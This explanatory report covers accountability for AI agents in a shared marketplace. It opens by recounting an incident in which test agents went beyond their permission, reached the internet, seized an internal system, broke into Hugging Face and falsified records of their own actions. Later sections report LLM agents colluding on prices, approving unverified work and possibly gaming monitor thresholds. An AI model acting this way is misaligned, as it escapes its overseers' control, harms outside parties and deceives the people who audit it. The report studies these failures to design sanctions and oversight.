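|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders trace suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system and shuts it down |
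| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

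Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company ran analysis agents over its event log to rebuild the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model was behind them.

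Three details in both companies' evidence established the connection. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also recorded the name of an OpenAI server and an account at an outside company that appeared in OpenAI's evidence too. The credentials alone pointed to the wrong people, because the agents had used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users.

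Most of the delay came from how OpenAI handled warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had missed and failed to act on several of them. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. By 5 July, staff had twice seen agents use the improvised message board, but incident response leaders did not yet know about it or understand its importance.

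OpenAI also let outsiders examine its agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

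Even this large record had gaps. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but they are a good reason to keep an agent's log in software that the agent cannot control.

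The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. These analysts missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. One also failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it gave a malicious code change a harmless description. METR noticed no deliberate lies but doubts it would have caught them.

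The two inquiries also disagree about motive. OpenAI's report describes agents that were looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Matching credentials established fairly quickly whose agents they were, but the models' written reasoning, which both inquiries had access to, did not settle why they acted.

METR's inquiry was not fully independent either. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. According to The Decoder, METR now argues that investigators need to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

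### Reports that other companies can match

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure. The disclosure had prompted OpenAI to contact Hugging Face within a day, but as a possible victim. A list of the affected credentials and the servers involved might have led OpenAI to search its own systems then.

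On the marketplace, a useful incident report would therefore contain details that other companies can look for in their logs, such as deal identifiers, message hashes and the credentials the agent used. It could leave out prices and negotiating positions. Publishing such details might warn an attacker, so members could instead send them to the operator, which would compare them across companies. Reid and colleagues observe that no organisation in a shared environment can reach the whole system on its own. Having the operator match reports would partly make up for this.

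Companies may still hesitate to report a failure that makes them look careless. METR admits that it worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern influenced how it drafted and edited its report, although it stands by its conclusions. If companies had a duty to report, reporting would depend less on goodwill, but they could still only report what their staff had recognised as an incident.

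Evidence can also disappear while a company is still working out what happened. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to a system where they could have edited it. METR considers it unlikely that they changed anything important but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly sent a hash of the board's contents to an outside party, METR could have checked for changes.

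## Sanctions and whether they deter

When the logs show that a supplier lied about its stock, the marketplace can penalise the supplier. The penalty may stop that supplier from lying again, but it deters other suppliers only if they expect to lose more by lying than they gain.

### When breaking a rule stops paying

Let G be the gain from a violation, p the probability that the marketplace detects it and attributes it to the right company, and S the penalty. A company that cares only about money has no reason to break the rule if

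pS > G.

Suppose a false claim about stock earns a supplier $1,000 and the marketplace catches one in five such claims. To deter such claims, the total penalty must exceed $1,000 / 0.2 = $5,000. If the supplier also has to return the $1,000, a fine above $4,000 is enough. A marketplace that can seize only a $2,000 deposit has to catch more than half of the false claims.

Detection and attribution matter equally. If monitors notice 40% of false claims and investigators trace half of those to a company, p is 20%. Doubling either figure halves the penalty the marketplace needs. Raising the penalty instead has a limit, because a supplier with $3,000 in assets cannot pay $5,000.

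Deterrence also depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught. A supplier that puts that chance at 5% will expect a $5,000 penalty to cost it only $250 on average.

### Whom a sanction can move

A running agent has no money of its own to lose. It can respond to a penalty only if the rule and the penalty reach it through its instructions, its record of past results or its training. Yan and colleagues describe older software agents that calculate the expected value of obeying or breaking a rule from the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. A language model may reason this way, but its design does not guarantee that it will.

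The developer can retrain the model or change the software around it, and one correction may reach thousands of suppliers. But the developer usually doesn't pay the fine, so it has little reason to act unless its customers complain or their contracts make it share the cost.

The principal is the natural target of a fine because it pays and can rewrite the agent's instructions, replace the agent or leave the marketplace. The experiments below test only the running agent, with no manager to see a fine and intervene, so they may understate how well sanctions would work on a real company.

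### A simulated market with public penalties

In *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested sanctions in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price.

Two firms each make products A and B. One can make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Their agents cannot exchange messages, but they see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes between rounds. The agents can collude by dividing the market, so that each firm leaves one product to the other. If prices start at $100 and fall in proportion to output, each product sells for about $63 when the firms compete and $70 when the lower-cost producer is the only seller.

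The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the agents received no rules about competition. In the second, called Constitutional, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion and market division. The third, called Institutional, added monitoring and penalties.

The core of the Institutional regime is a governance graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted change between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended. The rules follow a format that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed. Each rule states who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't (the "or else").

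A program called the Oracle checks each round's output for signs of coordination, such as high concentration or specialisation in one product. Another program, the Controller, applies the penalties. It can make only the changes the file lists, and it logs each one. Before every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status and the other firm's.

Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. After two rounds of improved behaviour, a fined firm can earn a credit and use it to lower its fine by one level.

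These rates can be compared with the deterrence condition. With the costs and demand above, the extra profit from dividing the market is about 20% of what a colluding firm earns. A 35% fine therefore deters a profit-maximising firm only if its chance of being fined exceeds about 56%. The chance must exceed 26% for a 75% fine and 20% for a 100% fine.

The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 according to how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels. They measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. In this example, independent firms would have about 64% and 36% of each product's sales, which gives 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54. If one firm sold everything, the sum would be 1, which is 86% higher. Anything more than 80% above the competitive level counts as severe collusion.

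| Average over 90 runs per regime | No rules | Written ban | Public penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the average collusion score in all six combinations of models, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models. The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

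The threat of penalties rarely kept agents from the flagged behaviour in the first place. The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one of these. The penalties seem to have corrected the behaviour more than they deterred it.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which told fined firms to "diversify across commodities", specific advice that the written ban did not repeat each round. A regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the advice contributed. The Oracle and the collusion score also both rely on concentration and specialisation, so the agents may have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered fines without competing harder.

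Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds, and that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They also chose the penalty settings by trying several candidates in that same market, though they collected new runs for the final comparison. Operators of a real marketplace would have less opportunity to experiment before setting penalties.

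### Penalties in other markets

No independent team appears to have repeated this experiment in the same market. The closest tests use a Bertrand market, in which firms choose prices instead of quantities.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents against each other for 300 rounds. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, agents with a prompt that encouraged high prices averaged 0.57. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the market reduced the average to 0.24, and a financial penalty reduced it to 0.08.

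The penalty grew with the harm. Each round, the simulation reduced a firm's profit π to

π − φX,

where X is the firm's accumulated overcharging and φ is a probability of detection that increases with the market price. The agents never learned this formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they recognised a regulator. They apparently adjusted to lower profits alone. With only seven runs per condition, the estimates are rough.

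Fines worked much less well in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices and a second copy, the "Warden", decided the fines. The firms' profits fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 on a similar scale from competition to monopoly, a change well within the margin of error.

The fines may have failed to deter collusion because they were smaller than the gain from it. Without fines, collusion had raised each firm's profit from 22.30 to 27.36, a gain of about 18% of the higher profit. The Warden's fines generally took only a few percent of profits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small fines fail but weak evidence about large ones.

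In the same study, telling the agents to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and reduced profits because the firms sold less. GPT-5.4 responded better to such prompts, so this result may largely reflect the limits of a small model.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Sanctions usually arrive after agents have learned to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether a penalty can still change their behaviour. Two agents check each other's work and may approve it only after reading a complete log. The log never fits through their message channel, so the rule requires them to reject everything. But they earn ten points for each correct verdict, and approval is usually correct, so pairs learn to approve without the log.

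Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and continued each pair's history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents still approved unverified work.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained ten-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
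| Ten-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cahyono's unexplained penalty had no significant effect, unlike the hidden penalty in Garra's market. This may be because Cahyono's penalty only cancelled the usual reward for approval, so pS roughly equalled G instead of exceeding it, and because the agents had only four episodes to adjust, compared with hundreds of rounds in Garra's simulation. A supplier's agent that closes a few large deals a year on a marketplace would have as little chance to learn from its results, so the operator should explain each penalty.

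Excluding one colluding agent did not stop the other from approving unverified work. When Cahyono replaced one agent after the reward had stopped, the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the new agent never did. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Pairs of two new agents colluded that quickly in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs.

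Agents colluded because the channel could not carry complete logs, and fixing the channel worked better than punishing them. After the fix, agents that had colluded approved only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. If the marketplace finds that many suppliers break the same rule, it should therefore check whether they can reasonably follow it.

### Choosing a sanction

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) groups sanctions for AI agents by whether they lower an agent's score, restrict its capabilities or limit its participation. A marketplace can apply each kind in several ways.

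| Sanction | Cost to the offender | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None at first | Mistakes by companies that want to comply | Costs nothing to a company about to leave |
| Throttling | Fewer messages or orders | Limiting harm during an investigation | Slows honest deals too |
| Suspension | Sales lost for a fixed period | Companies with steady trade | Customers with open orders may suffer |
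| Fine | Money | Companies that the operator can identify and collect from | May be too small, or impossible to collect |
| Forfeited deposit | Money the operator already holds | New or foreign companies | Ties up honest companies' money |
| Exclusion | All future sales on the marketplace | Serious or repeated fraud | Fails if the company can return under another name |
| Lower reputation | Fewer sales or lower prices | Companies that want to keep trading | Depends on honest ratings and lasting identities |

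A fine that does not depend on the harm also gives a cartel that expects to pay it no reason to charge less. Garra draws on an economic model by Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines alone do not change the price that an established cartel eventually charges. A $5,000 fine is the same whether suppliers add $50 or $500 to the price of each server, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge give them a reason to add less.

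Throttling agents' messages can punish companies that did nothing wrong. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave an overseer the power to permanently limit messages between sellers to five characters. According to Cahyono, monitoring with this restriction reduced coordination. But the limit applied to every seller, including any that had refused to collude.

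Deposits solve the problem of collecting penalties, because the marketplace already holds the money when something goes wrong. Honest companies bear the cost too. If 500 suppliers each deposit $2,000 that could have earned 8% a year, together they forgo $80,000 a year.

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion among robots and other agents that act in the physical world, and uses deposits to give colluders a reason to report each other. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and an agent that reports collusion receives a reward from the deposits of those it exposes.

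For example, two suppliers could each earn $1,000 by fixing prices. If a supplier that reports the other receives its $2,000 deposit, reporting pays better. The suppliers could respond by each giving the other $1,500 as a guarantee of silence. A supplier that reported would then forfeit its $1,500 and net only $500, so silence would pay better. Liu and colleagues anticipate this and keep reports anonymous, so colluders can't tell whose guarantee to seize. With only two suppliers, though, each would know who had reported it.

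Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Liu and colleagues' design requires anyone who makes a report to pay a separate deposit, which they lose if the report proves invalid. In their simulations and physical tests, the system performed about as well as one without collusion. However, the design assumes that an honest manager can judge each report, which may not hold if the manager is a marketplace operator that earns a fee on every sale.

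### Starting with small penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources such as pastures and irrigation water for generations. She found that lasting arrangements tended to use graduated sanctions. People who broke a rule for the first time usually received a small penalty, and penalties were larger for more serious or repeated violations.

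A small penalty can remind a member of the rules after a mistake and show the others that somebody is watching. A ruinous first penalty might drive that member away. On the marketplace, a supplier whose agent quotes an outdated stock level after a software update could receive a warning and a week to fix it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues apply the same idea in steps that run from warning to suspension.

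Small first penalties do little to deter deliberate fraud. If a false claim earns $1,000 and the marketplace catches one in five, a supplier makes five such claims on average by the time it is caught. It has then earned $5,000 and receives only a warning. Graduated sanctions therefore suit mistakes and small violations by companies that plan to stay in the marketplace. A supplier that takes payment for servers it never had should receive a first penalty near the top of the scale.

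Members of Ostrom's communities often enforced the rules themselves, which takes time and can cause conflict. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would accept such burdens. In each round, each of seven agents received 20 tokens and could contribute to a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. An agent that contributed nothing therefore ended up about 15 tokens richer than if it had contributed everything.

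Agents could join a group whose members could spend one token to take three from another member. If six members each spent one token on a free-rider, they would remove its entire advantage. But the models mostly used rewards instead. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average and punished about once for every 17 rewards, whereas people in a comparable experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

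Some reasoning models barely cooperated. Agents running o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may behave differently, but a marketplace shouldn't assume that its members' agents will pay to sanction one another.

### Reputation and cheap identities

A good reputation gives a supplier something to lose. Suppose exclusion would cost a supplier $6,000 in future profits. With a 20% chance of being caught, the supplier's expected loss from misconduct is $1,200, so the threat of exclusion deters misconduct that would gain it less than that. But if the supplier can return under a new name for a $100 fee and $400 in lost sales, exclusion costs it only $500 and deters only gains below $100.

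Owners can also evade graduated sanctions by opening new accounts, since each one starts again with a warning. Wiz counted about 88 agents for every human owner on Moltbook, so banning one agent would leave the average owner with about 87. An owner could also have their agents praise one another or complain about a rival.

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, proves a related result about sharing limited capacity. If a system treats N agents equally and ignores who owns them, a principal with m agents receives a share of m/N. For example, if ten buyers with one agent each compete for scarce servers, each buyer gets 10%. If one of them registers 90 more agents, that buyer gets 91%.

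A quota for each principal prevents this, because the buyer's 91 agents can take only 10% between them. The proof assumes that the marketplace knows which principal owns each agent.

Reputation and penalties are hard to escape when the marketplace knows which company is behind each agent. If it checks a company's registration before admitting its agents, it can attach ratings, fines and exclusions to the company, and these still apply if the company replaces its sales agent. The marketplace operator can keep the link between a company and its agents confidential, so that a buyer can use several agents without showing suppliers that they belong together.

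A fraudster can still set up new companies, which costs more than opening an account but may be worthwhile for an $18,500 payment. The marketplace could limit the size of a newcomer's first orders or require a larger deposit until the newcomer has a record. Either measure would also burden honest newcomers, and established suppliers would face less competition.

### Wrongful sanctions and appeals

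Penalties on innocent companies weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. Let q be the chance that a company receives the penalty even though it obeyed the rule. Obeying then has an expected cost of qS, so the condition becomes

(p − q)S > G.

When a company can gain $1,000 from a violation, violators have a 20% chance of being caught and innocent companies have a 5% chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed $6,667 to deter violations. The threshold would be $5,000 if innocent companies were never punished. No penalty would deter anyone if innocent companies were as likely to be punished as violators.

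The simulated Cournot market had some protection against such errors. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the Oracle's thresholds to keep false alarms rare, even though this meant missing some early collusion. The system refused 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. It relied mostly on warnings and fines, which are easier to reverse.

But a firm in this system can end a penalty only by waiting or changing its behaviour, which is little help to a firm that did nothing wrong. The system also grants relief from fines only when concentration is at most 0.65. If the less efficient firm's cost were $65 instead of $50, independent competition would leave it with about 11% of sales and produce a concentration of 0.81, too high for relief. The researchers knew the firms' costs and could choose thresholds to suit them, but a marketplace operator usually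 doesn't know those costs. Concentration also depends on both firms, so one firm's share can rise to 100% simply because the other stops making a product.

An appeal lets the accused company present this kind of evidence. Suppose appeals reverse 80% of wrongful penalties and mistakenly reverse 10% of justified ones. The chance of punishing an innocent company falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of punishing a violator falls from 20% to 18%. The penalty needed to deter violations drops from $6,667 to $5,882, so a reasonably accurate appeal process strengthens deterrence even though it lets some violators go.

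Appeals take time, which automated enforcement may not allow. In a programming example from Yan and colleagues, the agent Bob must collect a fine from the agent Alice within two seconds, or the system removes Bob. The deadline keeps Bob from ignoring the rule but gives Alice no time to object.

The choice of sanction also affects how much an appeal can repair. If the marketplace holds a disputed fine in a separate account, it can return the money. A supplier that loses $400 a day while suspended has lost $4,000 by the time it wins a ten-day appeal, and some of its customers may have found another supplier. Immediate suspension therefore makes sense mainly when the suspected violation could do more damage during the appeal than the suspension would. In other cases, the marketplace could limit the supplier's order size until someone has reviewed the evidence.

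The reviewer of an appeal should be independent of whoever imposed the penalty, especially if the operator keeps the fines. The supplier also needs to see the messages and the rule behind the accusation, even if the operator keeps the exact thresholds secret. Yan and colleagues include two roles that could use the results of appeals. A controller checks whether past sanctions changed behaviour, and a legislator uses that record to revise rules and sanctions. If suppliers keep winning appeals against the same rule, the marketplace should probably change it.

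## Reversing transactions, settling disputes and assigning liability

A fine may stop a supplier from cheating again, but the buyer's servers still lack the memory it paid for. To remedy that loss, someone has to undo the deal or compensate the buyer. How much of the deal can be undone depends on how far the purchase has gone, and who pays for the rest depends largely on contract and liability law that predates language models.

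### Undoing a purchase

A purchase is cheapest to undo before any goods or money have moved. The cooling-off period that Reid and colleagues propose would let a buyer cancel an order within, say, 48 hours. But agents could exploit a free right to cancel. If the price of the servers falls by $1,000 on the second day, the purchasing agent can cancel and reorder at the lower price, and the supplier bears the loss. A manager would rarely bother to do this, but an agent can check prices every minute. To discourage this, the marketplace could charge a cancellation fee or allow cancellations only for certain reasons, such as a duplicate order.

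With delayed settlement, the order binds both companies immediately, but the money and goods move later. US stock trades, for example, normally settle one business day after the trade. If the two companies compare their records in the meantime, they can correct a wrong quantity before anything ships.

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer confirms that the right servers have arrived. This protects the buyer if the supplier never delivers, and the supplier if the buyer cannot pay. But a buyer could withhold confirmation to press for a discount, so escrow services often release the money automatically after an inspection period. That period should be long enough for the buyer to install the servers and test the memory. The supplier has to wait for its money, but at 8% annual interest, a ten-day wait for $18,500 costs only about $41.

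Software can also undo a series of steps with compensating transactions, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. The designer pairs each step Tᵢ with a step Cᵢ that reverses its effect as far as possible. If a purchase fails after step k, the software runs Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁.

Suppose the marketplace reserves ten servers, takes the payment and books a courier, and the supplier then finds that the servers are damaged. The marketplace cancels the courier, refunds the payment and releases the reservation. This nearly restores the original situation, though the courier may keep a booking fee. Designers should therefore put irreversible steps last.

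### Harm that a refund cannot repair

Disclosing data can't be undone. If a purchasing agent sends a supplier a confidential network plan and the companies then cancel the deal, the supplier can delete its copy, but its engineers have already read the plan. The buyer also can't check whether other copies exist.

Under the US *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's software can sometimes undo the purchase. This right does not cover information the person has already accessed, because nobody can hand back access.

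Reversing a transaction also cannot restore lost time. A refund on 10 March does not help an office that opened without servers on 1 March. Reversal can harm outsiders too, for example if the supplier takes back servers that the buyer has already resold to another company.

After a leak, the injured company has to limit the damage and seek compensation. It can replace a leaked password quickly, but redesigning a network whose design has leaked takes months. The value of a leaked plan is hard to prove, so the companies could agree in advance on a reasonable sum for damages.

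### Payment disputes and their evidence

A buyer that paid by card can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the seller. The seller can contest the chargeback by sending evidence through its own bank. If the two banks cannot agree, the card network decides under its rules. Legal rights to dispute card payments mainly protect consumers, so a company buying servers depends more on the rules of the card network and of the company's own bank.

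Online marketplaces often run a similar process for payments they hold. They ask both sides for messages, tracking records and photographs, and then decide who receives the money. The table shows what evidence would help in disputes over the server purchase.

| Complaint | Useful evidence | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The servers never arrived | Courier's tracking record; receipt signed at the warehouse | Whether the box contained the right servers |
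| The servers have too little memory | Signed quote; photographs; test report | Whether someone removed memory after delivery |
| The agent ordered twice | Two orders that refer to the same quote | Whether the buyer wanted twenty servers |
| The agent had no permission | Signed mandate and its status at the time of the order | Whether hidden instructions had taken over the agent |

The payment protocol AP2 uses signed mandates that show what the buyer approved, which should make disputes about permission easier to settle. But these records may work against a buyer if an attacker hijacks their agent. If the hijacked agent buys poor servers within the approved conditions, every signature is genuine, and the buyer would struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

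If the companies disputed a term that the mandates do not cover, such as a warranty, they would have to rely on the signed checkout and their own logs.

A chargeback returns the money but doesn't settle the contract dispute, so the supplier can still sue for the price. Bank transfers are harder to reverse because, once the money has arrived, the sender's bank usually needs the recipient's cooperation. This is another reason to refuse a discount for paying outside the marketplace.

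### When a deal between two agents binds their principals

The supplier can sue for the price only if two programs can make a contract. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, they can, even if no person knew about or reviewed what the programs did. Nearly all US states have adopted this model act. The Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, for instance, repeats the rule.

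A contract normally requires intention, which is difficult to attribute to software. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws says the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. In its commentary, it treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds the tool's user generally responsible for the results. It also foresaw software that learns and rewrites its own instructions, and left courts free to consider those abilities.

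Courts could also borrow from the law of agency, which mainly concerns people who act for others. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the employer's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe is permitted. For example, if a company gives an employee the title "head of purchasing", a supplier can usually rely on that employee's order, even if it exceeds a limit the company set privately.

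By analogy, a company that registers a purchasing agent on a marketplace and lets it place orders would probably have to honour an ordinary order above a secret limit. Hiding the limit helps the company negotiate, but a supplier that cannot know the limit can reasonably rely on an order that exceeds it. The signing service described earlier solves this problem if the marketplace's rules state that an order binds the company only if it carries the company's own signature. The supplier can then recognise a valid order without learning the limit.

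The belief that an agent has authority must also be reasonable. If the purchasing agent orders 10,000 servers for an office of 20 people, the supplier should probably ask before shipping.

The act has some rules for errors that occur when records pass between the parties. Suppose the companies agree that the sales agent will repeat every quantity back to the purchasing agent. If a fault changes an order for 10 servers into one for 100, and the sales agent skips the check that would have revealed the change, the buyer, which followed the procedure, can avoid the effect of the error.

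A person who types 100 instead of 10 into a seller's website has a further right to cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the error. The person must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This right does not cover errors by a company's own agent, which fall under the general law of mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal applied that law to two automated trading systems in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

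### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the orders that kept trading going there, using a program that read prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make related changes to this program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the exchange ran short of these orders.

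B2C2 traded on the exchange with its own software, which calculated prices from other traders' orders. The software's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders to calculate one. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

Two other traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because few orders were left, the exchange's software wrongly flagged these traders as possibly unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

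The exchange settled the trades immediately, even though the two traders did not have enough bitcoin to pay. When Quoine noticed the next day, it cancelled the trades and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued.

The reversal broke Quoine's terms of use, under which a filled order was irreversible. Quoine argued that this rule bound only its users, but the court found no such exception in the text. Quoine also pointed to a risk statement on its website, in which it reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine had not properly told users that this statement changed their contract. The statement would not have applied anyway, because it covered only prices that the system had calculated wrongly, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price that Boonen had programmed.

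Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known and behaved unconscionably.

Nobody saw the trades being made, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this.

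The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority accepted these findings and also held that the two traders had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of their contracts with B2C2. The contracts therefore remained valid, and Quoine was liable for breaking its own contract with B2C2.

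B2C2 won only part of its case. The appeal court rejected its claim that Quoine held the bitcoin in trust. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had since risen sharply, and left the amount of damages to be decided later.

Jonathan Mance, one of the five appeal judges, dissented. He would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have thought on learning of the trades and the circumstances. It seemed clear that such a person would have suspected an error, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Mance argued that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that a court should be able to undo an obvious error if doing so would not harm innocent third parties.

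His approach seems closer to what most traders would consider fair, but the majority's approach offers more certainty, and Quoine could easily have protected itself with a clear clause. A marketplace for servers should therefore state in its terms who may reverse a deal, how abnormal the price must be, how long they have to reverse it and what happens if someone has resold the goods. It also has to tell its members when it changes these terms.

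The majority's test is harder to apply to language models. A model can make different offers from the same instructions, and the engineer who wrote them may never have considered the situation. Unlike B2C2's program, a model may also recognise a mistake. Suppose a supplier quotes $185 instead of $18,500, and the purchasing agent writes "probably a typing error, accept quickly" in its reasoning trace. If only human knowledge counts and nobody read the trace, the buyer could claim not to have known. That would reward companies for not checking what their agents do, so courts have good reason to extend the test.

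### Who should be liable

Under contract law, many disputes between buyer and supplier can be settled without deciding who was careless. A supplier that promised 128 GB of memory and delivered 64 GB has broken its promise, even if it tested its sales agent thoroughly. Fault matters more when an agent harms someone outside the contract, or when the company that paid compensation wants to recover the money from someone else.

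| Who might pay | Main argument for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Principal that deployed the agent | Chose the task, gained from the agent and could limit it | May not understand or be able to fix a fault in the model |
| Developer of the model or agent | Can correct a fault for every customer | Does not control how each customer uses the agent |
| Platform operator | Sees both sides and can pause or reverse deals | May see nothing wrong, and did not make the promise |

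In the purchase, the other company would naturally pursue the principal first because it knows who the principal is. The Singapore Court of Appeal held Quoine liable as an operator because it broke its own promise. The court did not hold Quoine liable for the trades themselves, which were contracts between the traders.

Developers may also face claims. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants. The online overview *Governance & Regulation* reports that in July 2024 a US judge let a discrimination claim against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

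Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took too little care. Suppose its agent has a 5% chance each year of leaking another firm's data and causing $10,000 in harm. A filter that costs $300 a year would cut this chance to 1%. The filter would reduce expected harm by $400 a year, more than it costs, so a company that leaves it out is careless. Under a strict liability rule, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. It would still buy the filter, because that would save it an average of $100 a year.

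Negligence and strict liability differ in how they treat the remaining 1%, which represents $100 of expected harm a year. Suppose the agent earns the company $350 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the company pays only the $300 for the filter, so it makes $50 and keeps using the agent, even though the expected harm to others is greater than that profit. Under strict liability, the company also pays for the $100 of harm, so it would lose $50 a year and stop using the agent.

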